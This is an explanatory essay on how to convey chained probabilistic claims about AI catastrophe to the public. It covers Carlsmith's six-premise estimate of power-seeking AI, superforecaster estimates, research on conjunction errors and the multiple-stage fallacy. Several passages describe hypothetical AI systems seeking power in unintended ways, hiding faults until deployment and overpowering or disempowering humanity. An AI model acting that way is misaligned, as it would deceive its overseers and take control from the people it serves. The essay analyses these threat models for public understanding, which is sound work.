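# How to explain AI risk to the public when the claim is a chain of uncertain steps

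## What does a chained claim about AI risk say?

Some people who study artificial intelligence (AI), and some who build it, think it could end in catastrophe for humanity. Few of them call this certain. They usually forecast that if companies build systems of a particular kind, and if those systems turn out to pursue goals that nobody intended, then people may lose control of them, and the damage may be permanent. Such a forecast is a chained claim because the outcome depends on several uncertain steps, each of which depends on the ones before it.

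Explaining such a forecast to the public is a task in risk communication, the field that studies how specialists tell other people about danger. Much of that field developed around hazards with one step and a long record, such as the side effects of a medicine. A chained claim about AI has many steps and no record, so a listener can misunderstand it in more places. Misunderstanding the claim is also different from disagreeing with it, since one listener may follow every step and still think the speaker is wrong, while another may be alarmed by something the speaker never claimed.

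### The parts of the claim

In its shortest form, the claim is "X makes Z likely with probability P, with consequence Y". Here is a made-up example: "If companies build AI systems that outperform people at most work, there is a one-in-ten chance that we lose control of them by 2050, and civilisation would not recover." The condition (X) is that companies build the systems. The outcome (Z) is the loss of control, its probability (P) is one in ten, and the consequence (Y) is that civilisation never recovers. The example also includes a time span, "by 2050". Speakers often leave this out, but it changes the probability a good deal, since a longer span gives more time for the outcome to happen.

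The one in ten in this sentence applies only if the condition is met. Someone who thinks companies have a 50% chance of building such systems by 2050 should put the chance of both things happening at 5%, but readers can't tell from the sentence how likely the speaker thinks the condition is. The word "makes" also adds a causal claim. Saying that X makes Z likely means that Z is more probable with X than without it, and a single probability can't show that.

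Most real warnings have more than one condition, and some of those conditions are themselves forecasts. Each of these forecasts is a step in the chain, with its own probability.

### Multiplying along the chain

Here is an invented chain of four steps that would all happen by 2050. The numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not evidence about real AI.

| Step | Probability, given the steps above it | Probability that the chain gets this far |
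|---|---|---|
| Developers build highly capable AI systems | 80% | 80% |
| Operators give those systems wide autonomy | 60% | 48% |
| The systems pursue unintended goals | 50% | 24% |
| Nobody stops them in time | 40% | 9.6% |

If disaster is certain once all four steps have happened, the overall probability of disaster by this route is 9.6%. Otherwise, the chain needs a fifth step.

The figures in the middle column are conditional probabilities. The probability of B given A is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that A happens:

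P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

In words: set aside every future in which A fails, and ask how much of what remains contains B. Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the product rule, and the rule extends to as many steps as the chain has:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A statement that several things are all true is a conjunction. Its probability can never exceed that of its least probable part.

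The words "given A" affect the arithmetic. In the invented chain, the 60% for autonomy applies only to futures in which capable systems exist. Across all futures the figure is 48%, because operators cannot give autonomy to systems that don't exist. A listener who multiplied that 48% by the 80% for capable systems would count the first step twice and get 38.4%. Multiplying unconditional probabilities is safe only when the steps are independent, meaning that learning about one doesn't change the probability of the other, as with two coin tosses. Steps in a story about AI are rarely independent. For example, whatever leads a system to pursue unintended goals may also make those goals hard to detect, in which case the third step makes the fourth more probable. A speaker who gives 40% for the fourth step should already have allowed for this.

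The same chain also gives several correct figures for the chance of disaster. It is 9.6% overall, 12% if capable systems arrive, 20% if operators also give them wide autonomy, and 40% if the systems then also pursue unintended goals. A speaker can go from 9.6% to 40% without changing their opinion, by assuming more of the steps.

The other 90.4% covers four outcomes. In 20% of futures, nobody builds the systems. In 32%, they exist but work under close control. In 24%, they have autonomy and do what their makers intended. In the remaining 14.4%, they pursue unintended goals and somebody stops them, though the people living through that would hardly feel safe.

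### Several routes to the same outcome

A chain describes one route, and there may be others. A statement that at least one of several things is true is a disjunction, and the rule for two things is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction stops futures that contain both from counting twice. For example, suppose the invented chain is joined by a second invented route, with a probability of 5%, in which a person deliberately uses a capable system to cause the same disaster by 2050. The total is then at least 9.6%, if the second route occurs only in futures where the first does too, and at most 14.6%, if the two never occur together. If they were independent, it would be about 14.1%. Adding a route can raise the total or leave it unchanged, whereas adding a step to a chain can only lower that chain's probability or leave it unchanged.

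*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses this difference to classify models of catastrophe. In a conjunctive model the disaster happens only if several conditions all hold, while in a disjunctive model any one of several is enough. The entry treats both as simplifications, since a real disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. Its example of a disjunctive model is the work of the AI researcher Nate Soares, and its example of a conjunctive one is the report by Joe Carlsmith whose numbers appear below.

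A chained claim can also be stated in terms of safety without changing its meaning. If all four steps must happen for the chain to end in disaster, then the failure of any one step is enough to avoid disaster by that route.

### What kind of number it is

When a surgeon tells a patient that 2% of such operations lead to an infection, the 2% is a frequency that somebody found by counting operations and infections. Nobody can count past cases in which humanity lost control of advanced AI, so a probability for that event has to be a credence, a person's degree of belief stated as a number. Credences are not arbitrary, because we can check a forecaster who gives many of them by seeing whether about one in ten of the events rated at 10% happened. But for a single event that has never happened, two careful people can hold different credences without either having miscounted, and no single outcome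 would prove a 10% credence wrong.

Probability is also separate from the size of the loss. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. If the disaster at the end of the invented chain would kill a million people, the expected loss is 9.6% of a million, or 96,000 lives. Expected loss is useful for comparing dangers, and it explains why a modest probability can justify a large effort. But it describes a danger poorly, because very different situations can have the same expected loss. A certain loss of 96,000 lives and a 0.96% chance of losing ten million both come to 96,000. There is also no agreed figure to multiply by when the consequence is the end of civilisation.

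### A real chain: Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a chained claim and shows all of its numbers. Carlsmith, a philosopher, first released the report in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His figures are now of historical interest, and he abandoned his total estimate within about a year, but few warnings about AI show so clearly where a number came from.

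Carlsmith's report is about AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, strategy or hacking; they make and carry out plans; and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. He asked whether such systems would seek power in ways nobody intended, and how badly that might end. The table puts his premises in simpler words, and the values in its last column are calculated by simple multiplication.

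| By 2070: | Carlsmith's probability, given the premises above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
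| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives a short argument for each number. The first number is his own forecast of AI progress, which he invites readers to replace with theirs. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, to allow for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised tools might do most of the work and few people would need systems that plan.

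He found the third premise the hardest to judge and gave it a probability of 40%. Developers search for systems that score well on behaviour they can measure, but they do not directly choose or understand the resulting objectives, so it is hard to guarantee that a system is safe. However, testing should expose many faulty systems before release, and training might remove most visible power-seeking. A system would also need rather specific incentives to hide its faults until deployment.

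Carlsmith writes that the probability of the fourth premise "goes up a lot" once one grants the second and third, because in those futures people are probably already building systems that are both dangerous and tempting to use. A reader who judged the fourth premise from the position of 2021, without assuming the earlier ones, would be answering a different question. The appendix contains a smaller example of conditional probability, in which Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises and drops the one about incentives. His figure for the difficulty of building safe systems falls from 40% to 35%, because if strong incentives aren't assumed, a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying. The shorter chain, 65% × 35% × 20%, again gives about 5%.

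The fifth premise requires harm far greater than a trillion dollars in damage. That sum is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and people might respond effectively after damage on that scale. Carlsmith thought this was possible but far from certain.

He rounded the product to about 5%, and added that he would probably raise it by a percentage point or two to cover cases of power-seeking in which one of the premises is false, for instance if somebody built such a system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. The six-premise chain is only one route to this kind of catastrophe, so its probability is a lower bound on the total. His estimate excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to gain power for themselves.

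In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to above 10%. The note gives only the new total, but moderate changes to several of the six probabilities are enough to double their product. With invented figures of 75%, 90%, 50%, 75%, 45% and 95%, none more than ten points above his originals, the total is already 10.8%. In November 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology such companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. This figure has no end date, so it is not directly comparable with his earlier estimates of 5% and above 10%, which both run to 2070.

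### What the numbers were for

Carlsmith says he used numbers because a phrase like "significant risk" hides what its author thinks, while explicit figures let people find the premise on which they disagree. He did not write the report as a public warning. As he later recalled, Open Philanthropy wanted this kind of research so that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust its staff could follow their reasoning and either accept it or point to the mistake. The team knew that most of its potential audience would never read that closely. A reader with an afternoon can work through the six premises, but a listener who hears only the "5%" misses most of what the report was meant to provide.

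He also asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, and when he used high figures for every premise, the total was about 40%. He points out that the people he discusses AI with are mostly already worried about it, and he mentions the objection, still disputed, that multiplying the probabilities of many premises biases the result.

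Carlsmith hoped that putting numbers on the premises would help to locate disagreement, and it did. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting events, to estimate the same six premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports their median answers from May 2023 as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith for the first three premises, which concern the systems, the incentives and the technical difficulty. Multiplying through the fourth premise, the trillion dollars of damage, gives similar results, about 10% for them and 13.5% for him, so the expected loss is at least $100 billion on either set of figures. After the fifth premise, the loss of human power, the results differ by a factor of ten, at about 0.5% and 5.4%. Even one forecaster using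 one chain therefore has no single answer to "how likely is an AI disaster?", because the probability depends on the size of the disaster.

The sixth premise is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines, loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. Whether the premise holds depends partly on what the AI systems would then do with the world and partly on what a person values. Carlsmith gave it a probability of 95% and the superforecasters gave it 40%, a gap he regards as substantially a matter of ethics. The consequence in a claim about AI risk can therefore include a judgement about how bad something is, even when it is worded as a fact.

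The superforecasters gave an overall 1% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 through all six premises. (Multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2%, but medians of separate answers need not multiply to the median of the totals.) They also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that it would escape human control and cause a catastrophe by 2200. The 1% and the 6% are compatible because the 6% is conditional on general intelligence by 2070, which the group thought less likely than not, and covers 130 more years. Multiplying the 6% by the 40% gives a 2.4% chance of general intelligence by 2070 followed by such a catastrophe by 2200.

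Rewording a claim can change the probability a person gives it as much as changing its date can. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument in plainer terms, and warns that its claims are related to his premises but not identical. "By 2070" becomes "the not-too-distant future". The third premise, which compares the difficulty of building safe systems with that of building tempting but dangerous ones, becomes the claim that some capable systems will develop goals at odds with human goals. The new version is far easier to understand, but it is also easier to satisfy, so a person could consistently give it 90% while giving the original 40%.

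### What a listener has to keep hold of

Someone who heard the 2021 claim and understood it would be able to report the following:

- The 5% is the probability that all six premises hold. It is not the probability of any one of them.
- Each premise's own number takes the earlier premises as true.
- The figure runs to 2070, and a later date would raise it.
- The outcome is that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems which nobody meant to have it. Lost jobs and criminal misuse are outside the claim, and it does not require that everyone dies.
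- The 5% already contains a judgement about how bad that outcome would be, because the sixth premise gives a 95% probability that it is an existential catastrophe. For the loss of power alone the figure is 5.4%.
- The number is one person's credence, and no count of past cases stands behind it.
- The remaining 95% includes futures that go badly in other ways.

None of this obliges the listener to accept the 5% figure. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, put his own numbers into the argument before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then thought he had given the fourth premise too low a probability and moved to about 4%. He attributed the remaining difference to being more hopeful about possible remedies.

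## Can people combine the probabilities of several steps?

A speaker who gives the probabilities of four steps but no overall probability leaves the listener to multiply them. Psychologists have tested people on problems of this kind since at least the 1960s. In most of their experiments, people tended to overestimate the probability that several things would all happen and underestimate the probability that at least one of several things would happen.

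### Problems with a known answer

The cleanest tests use marbles, dice or spinners, because the experimenter can calculate the right answer. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between two gambles, one depending on a single event and the other on a series of such events. By choosing, people show which gamble they think is more likely to win without having to state a number. In an invented example, one bet wins on a single draw with a 50% chance, while another wins the same prize only if five draws in a row succeed, each with an 85% chance. The five-draw bet wins 44% of the time, so anyone who prefers it has probably overestimated the chance that all five draws succeed. The choices in the experiment fitted a pattern in which people judged the probability of the compound event to be too close to the probability of its parts, so they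 overestimated conjunctions (every event happens) and underestimated disjunctions (at least one happens).

In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (1985), Fischhoff showed people sets of three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked them directly for the probability that all three arrows would stop in the black. The participants were paid volunteers who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon student newspaper. The table gives their mean estimates for sets of three equal spinners, next to results that Fischhoff quotes from two earlier studies, one by Bar-Hillel and one by Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971).

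| Chance of each of the three events | Correct chance of all three | Mean estimate in Fischhoff | Earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 34% | 30% (Cohen and colleagues) |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% | 11% (Cohen and colleagues), 15% (Bar-Hillel) |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% | |

People overestimated by a larger factor when the correct probability was smaller. Their estimates of the chance that three events would all happen were a little under three times the correct figure when each event had an even chance, and about forty times when each had a one in eight chance.

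These averages mix people who behaved very differently. Fischhoff counted how often each person gave all three events together a higher probability than the least likely one had alone, which is impossible. Over 12 sets of spinners, 45% of the participants made this error no more than twice, and 27% made it at least ten times. For the three small spinners in the bottom row of the table, the consistent people's mean estimate was 2%, which was still about ten times too high, and the inconsistent people's was 17%. One group of participants saw no spinners and only read the three chances as percentages, which is what an audience usually gets from a speaker. They did no better, and divided almost evenly between people who almost never made the error and people who nearly always did.

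Fischhoff also reversed the task. He gave people three blank spinners and asked them to colour in black sectors so that a player would have a 25% chance of landing on black on all three. They coloured about 40% of each spinner, which gives a chance of about 6%.

He then asked about disjunctions. He showed participants 12 separate spinners with black sectors of various sizes. They expected about four of the arrows to stop in the black, which agreed well with their estimates for the individual spinners. But they put the chance that at least one arrow would stop in the black at 67%, when their estimates for the individual spinners implied 99.6%.

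### When an added detail makes a forecast seem likelier

People sometimes judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. The best-known example in their paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) is a description of Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

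Expert knowledge did little to prevent the error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, the doctors ranked the combination of a typical symptom and an unusual one above the unusual one alone in 91% of direct comparisons. Training in statistics helped more, but only when the two statements were easy to compare. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error about Linda.

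The items closest to a warning about AI are forecasts. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chances of several events in 1983. Half of them judged "a massive flood somewhere in North America" that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half judged an earthquake in California causing a flood in which more than 1,000 people drown. The earthquake version describes only one way of getting such a flood and should have received the lower figure, but the average was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood and 2.2% for the flood. (Both are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers.)

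They repeated the exercise with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and their average was 0.47%. Adding the invasion made the forecast seem more than three times as likely. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Similarly, people who hear a detailed warning about AI rarely also hear the version without the details.

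### Why the estimates come out too high

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which lead to different predictions for a chain like the invented one above, with steps of 80%, 60%, 50% and 40%.

Anchoring means starting from a number already in view and adjusting it too little. A listener who anchors on the first step starts at 80% and comes down a bit for each later step, but stays well above the correct 9.6%. The direct evidence is thin. When Fischhoff asked people to make their lotteries look more attractive without changing the chance of winning, they made the first spinner the most favourable, so they evidently expected other people to anchor on it. But describing the spinners as played one after another, instead of all at once, made no reliable difference to people's estimates. He also always showed the smallest sector first, so we can't tell from his results whether any anchoring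 was on the first event or the least likely one.

Another mistake is to use every step but average the probabilities instead of multiplying them. The four steps average 57.5%, six times their product of 9.6%. Joe Carlsmith's six premises from 2021 average 64% and multiply to about 5%. Adding a step can also raise the average, although it can never raise the product. If a speaker adds a fifth step with a probability of 90%, the product falls to 8.6%, but the average rises to 64%.

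Few people take a plain average. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a version that gives more weight to the lower probability. For two events, with A the less likely one, it is

estimate of P(A and B) = 0.8 × P(A) + 0.2 × P(B)

For chances of 50% and 80%, this rule gives 56%, while multiplying them gives 40%. The result is never lower than the probability of the less likely event, and it is too high unless both events are certain or both are impossible. Applying the rule pair by pair along the four-step chain gives about 43%, though the experiments used problems with only two events.

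To see whether practice would help, Nilsson and colleagues had 29 students at the University of Basel learn the contents of five boxes of marbles by watching draws from them. Most were psychology students who had taken a statistics course. After 40 draws from each box, they estimated the chance of particular single draws and of particular pairs of draws from two boxes. Their estimates were on average 3 percentage points too high for single draws and 18 points too high for pairs. Another 40 draws per box made them better at ranking the pairs from likely to unlikely but barely reduced the overestimate for pairs, which was still 17 points.

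Students judged pairs more accurately when they did not have to remember their earlier estimates. In a second experiment with 41 students, about half could see their own estimates for the single draws on the screen while they judged the pairs, and the others had to remember them. Estimates for pairs were 8 points too high on average for students who could see their numbers and 20 points too high for those who relied on memory. Weighted averaging predicted the answers better than multiplying did for 18 of the 21 students who relied on memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their numbers. Seeing the numbers did not make students who averaged start multiplying, however. By the last round, 8 of those 20 students rarely rated a pair as more likely than the less likely of its two draws, while 6 did so more than nine times in ten. Students who averaged did so more consistently when they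 could see their numbers.

Averaging also explains the mistakes about disjunctions. The two invented routes to disaster, at 9.6% and 5%, average 7.3%, which is less than the first route alone. A speaker who mentions the second route could therefore make the danger seem smaller. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found this kind of error in judgments about real upcoming events, such as election results and baseball standings. In their first study, of 105 law-office clients, students and university staff, more than half ranked "A or B" below A or below B on each problem. In the second, with 174 students, the error appeared more than 80% of the time. People most often placed "A or B" between its two parts, as averaging predicts. Changing the wording to "A or B, or both" made no difference, so people had not simply taken "or" to exclude both.

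But averaging cannot explain all of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They described a college runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06 and asked 96 students to rank several outcomes by probability. Almost half ranked "a second half-mile under 1:55 and a mile under four minutes" above each of those two outcomes alone. An average of two probabilities cannot be higher than both, so these students must have been doing something else.

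Tversky and Kahneman thought the parts seemed to fit together because of a causal link, since a fast second half would explain a fast mile. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, and the first estimate raises the second. In the four-step chain, they would judge whether people could stop AI systems that already exist, have autonomy and pursue unintended goals, and then use that 40% instead of the 9.6% for the whole chain.

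Researchers tested whether a causal link between two facts contributes to the error by comparing two versions of a problem. In one, 115 students read about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In the other, the heart attack was still Mr F.'s, but the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G. The separate facts were as probable as in the first version, but age could no longer explain the heart attack, and the error rate among 90 students fell to 29%. The causal link therefore accounts for much of the error in this problem but leaves a good deal unexplained. People also overestimate the probability of conjunctions in problems about spinners and marbles, where there are no causal links.

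There is also a more charitable explanation, in which people reason correctly and random noise spoils the result. Fintan Costello proposed it and later developed it with Paul Watts. In their model a person judges a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit, but misreads each case with some small probability d. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is then

(1 − 2d) × p + d

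If d, the chance of miscounting a case, is 10%, people estimate a true probability of 9.6% as 17.7% on average, because when an event is rare, many more cases can be wrongly counted as the event than wrongly left out. In a single judgment, noise can also push the estimate for a conjunction above the estimate for one of its parts.

Noise probably adds to the overestimation but is probably not the main source of it. If it were, the people whose answers varied most from one time to the next should make the most conjunction errors. Nilsson and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two in their first experiment. In the second, among the students who could see their numbers, those who made the error nearly every time were also the most consistent in their estimates. The size of the errors is also hard to explain by noise. A person would have to misread almost three cases in ten to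 turn a true 12.5% into the 34% that Fischhoff observed, yet his participants judged single spinners quite accurately. Costello and Watts allow more noise for conjunctions than for single events, but the conjunctions would need far more.

These explanations may each apply in different cases. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones. She concluded that people use different strategies in different situations, and that all of them lead to overestimation. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people may average probabilities when they get them as numbers. On that view, a listener who hears four percentages is likely to average them, while one who hears the same chain as a story without numbers is more likely to judge how coherent the story is.

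### Whether "probable" means something else

The psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argue that some of these answers are not mistakes. In everyday speech, "probable" can mean plausible, believable or supported by the evidence. The experimenter supplies a description of Linda, so a cooperative reader assumes that it matters and looks for the answer it supports. "Feminist bank teller" fits the description better than "bank teller". Similarly, a listener who calls a long argument about AI "quite likely" may mean that it makes sense, without having a number in mind.

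The objection has some merit for the Linda problem. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement they would bet $10 on, instead of which was more probable, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, compared with the 85% who had called it more probable. Some of that drop may be due to removing the word "probable", but a bet also makes people think about when they would lose, which is how Tversky and Kahneman explained the result. Asking for counts, such as how many people out of 100, also tends to reduce the error.

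Misreading the word "probability" does much less to explain the other results. Tversky and Kahneman offered 260 students $25 if a sequence of colours they chose came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. About half of the students played for real money. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The extra green makes the sequence less likely to come up, but also makes it look more typical of a mostly green die. About two-thirds of those playing for real money chose the longer sequence, though nobody had mentioned probability. Bar-Hillel also inferred her results from choices between gambles. Nilsson and colleagues explained to their participants what a probability was and paid them for accuracy, so a misread word does not explain estimates that were 17 points too high.

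### From marbles to a forecast about AI

None of these experiments used a chained claim about AI. The closest in form was a version of Fischhoff's spinner task about a toxic landfill, in which the chemicals had to leak, a person had to be exposed to them, and the exposure had to make that person ill. About half of the participants gave consistent answers and about a quarter broke the rule almost every time, which was similar to the results with plain spinners. Whether the person at risk was a stranger or the participant made no difference.

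People also seem to make this error with one-off events. The 1982 forecasts concerned single events whose probabilities nobody could look up in a table. Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird (2012), in *The Probabilities of Unique Events*, found that people's estimates of a conjunction often fell about midway between their estimates of its two parts, and that people made the same mistakes when they answered in words such as "highly improbable". Fischhoff had 43 people think up their own events, such as a weather event with a 5% chance and a political event with a 25% chance, and then combine them in threes. Only a third of them respected the limit on all four questions. With unique events, an experimenter usually cannot say how far an estimate is from the truth, but can still show that a person's estimates contradict one another.

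The size of the error is harder to predict for the four-step chain, whose product is 9.6%. That is close to the 12.5% probability of three even chances all coming up, for which Fischhoff's participants gave a mean estimate of 34%. Plain averaging would have given 50%. An audience that behaved like those participants might therefore give estimates about three times too high on average, with some listeners close to the right answer and others above 50%. People do give lower estimates for longer conjunctions, but not low enough. According to *The Conjunction Effect*, they judge conjunctions of three statements less likely than conjunctions of two.

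The spinners are independent but the steps of the chain are not, which complicates this comparison. A listener who takes the chain's four figures as unconditional could consistently give all four steps together any chance from zero to 40%, depending on how strongly the steps seem to go together. A guess of 20% might therefore reflect a sensible view about dependence, but a guess of 57.5% is too high under any such view, because all four steps together can't be more likely than the least likely step.

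The participants also had no reason to doubt the numbers they saw, so the experiments tested only how people combine probabilities they have accepted. A listener may instead reject the first step of an argument about AI and put the whole chain near zero. A speaker can state the combined probability so that the audience doesn't have to work it out, but Fischhoff expected many people who saw both the steps and the correct answer to be struck by how low the answer was. He could not say whether they would reject one of the figures, become confused, or come to understand how conjunctions work. Suppose a listener hears four fairly high probabilities and guesses that the combined figure is "about even". If the speaker then says "about 10%", the listener may well suspect that the speaker is backing down.

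## Does splitting a risk into steps distort the estimate?

Multiplying 80%, 60%, 50% and 40% gives 9.6%, but some of the people most worried about AI would distrust that estimate. They think forecasters who split an event into steps tend to give each step too low a probability, which makes the product much too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning about AI, named this alleged error the multiple-stage fallacy.

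### Six stages for Donald Trump

Yudkowsky's example is "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive, from an early free-for-all to an endgame at the party's convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

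Trump won the nomination, but that alone doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry that sets out Yudkowsky's argument, focuses on the last two stages. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four, so Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, put the chance at 75%, which could mean, for instance, an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Silver's estimates for those two stages should have assumed that Trump had already passed the first four. The entry suggests that Silver was probably still picturing the Trump of the previous summer.

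Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's later admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", but it is unclear whether the stages caused the error. Princeton Election Consortium's *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* offers another explanation. Many analysts were committed to "The Party Decides", a theory that support from party insiders predicts the nominee better than early polls do, and so found it hard to accept the polls. A forecaster who held that theory would probably have given Trump a low chance even without splitting the forecast into six stages. The election therefore illustrates the fallacy but is weaker evidence that the fallacy is common.

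### Why the product might be too low

Arbital's explanation combines several mechanisms, and a forecaster can avoid one of them and still fall for another.

The one that best fits Silver's case is a failure to update each step on the earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether a candidate is strong or weak and thinks both equally likely. A strong candidate has a 90% chance of passing any stage and a weak one has a 10% chance. The chance of passing the first stage is then 50%. But a candidate who passes it is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second stage is 82%, and for the third it is 89%. The chance of passing all six is

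½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 26.6%

A forecaster who used 50% throughout would get 1.6%, which is about 17 times too low. Knowing the rule about conditional probabilities may not be enough to prevent this. Arbital tentatively suggests that people change their minds much less when they imagine being surprised than when they really are. In the invented AI chain, someone who trusts developers to be careful has to estimate the last step by imagining that developers have already given wide autonomy to systems with unintended goals. Those developers have probably been less careful than this person expected, and the estimate should reflect that.

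Reluctance to give extreme probabilities has a similar effect. In the invented chain, the chance that developers build highly capable systems is 80%. If a speaker splits this step into five smaller ones, such as having enough chips, enough electricity and enough money, a listener has to give each about 96% to get back to 80%, which can feel rash. A listener who says 90% each time ends up with 59%, and the whole chain falls from 9.6% to 7.1%, although the listener has learned nothing new about AI. A motivated sceptic can keep adding steps to make the total as low as they like.

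It is doubtful that people really are this timid. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which 66 people picked the more frequent of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. Almost a quarter of their answers came with odds longer than 100 to 1. When they gave odds of exactly 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, when they should have been right 99% of the time. They were much too willing to give extreme odds, though they were answering factual questions and not forecasting. Arbital's answer is that the fallacy is most dangerous for people who have read such studies and learned to distrust any estimate of 90%. If so, it is mainly a problem for trained forecasters and their readers, and less so for the general public.

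The remaining mechanism is that forecasters leave out alternative routes. Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never took place. Multiplying by the probability of a step that may be unnecessary makes the total too low, as does leaving out a separate route.

### How much the errors matter

The four-step chain shows how sensitive a product is to its inputs.

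| Change to the chain | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| No change | 9.6% |
| Every step 10 points higher | 18.9% |
| Every step 10 points lower | 4.2% |
| First two steps 10 points higher, last two 10 points lower | 7.6% |
| A second, independent route that also has a 9.6% chance | about 18% |

Two people whose estimates differ by at most 20 percentage points on each step can therefore differ by a factor of 4.5 on the total. A 10-point change also affects the total more when the step is unlikely than when it is likely. Raising the first step from 80% to 90% brings the total to 10.8%, while raising the last from 40% to 50% brings it to 12%.

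Rough guesses are not a serious problem in themselves, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, as the fourth row shows. The multiple-stage fallacy occurs only when the guesses are wrong in the same direction, and the mechanisms above would all push them down.

### A dispute about five stages

The charge comes up regularly in arguments about AI. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated the risk that AI systems with unintended goals would kill or disempower everyone. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an AI safety researcher, lists the five stages of his estimate. The blogger gives a 90% chance that people build superintelligent agents, 30% that ordinary training leaves them with dangerous goals, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the systems down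 after a near miss, and 80% that they can then overpower humanity. The product is 2.6%, which he considers appallingly high.

Bentham's Bulldog denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy. He wrote that he had estimated each stage on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that even then disaster was far from guaranteed. He thought Silver's case was different because once Trump had survived three stages, he would very likely survive the rest.

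The reply accuses him of all three errors anyway. He had defended his figures partly by taking "the outside view on each step", judging a step by what usually happens in uncertain matters rather than by its own details. The reply objects that this can't work deep in a chain, where a forecaster is supposed to be imagining one quite specific future. It also lists routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. People might misuse an AI system that does what they want (Bentham's Bulldog counts this separately, at 8%), a single rogue system might do terrible harm even if most others are safe, and humanity might lose its influence gradually without any takeover.

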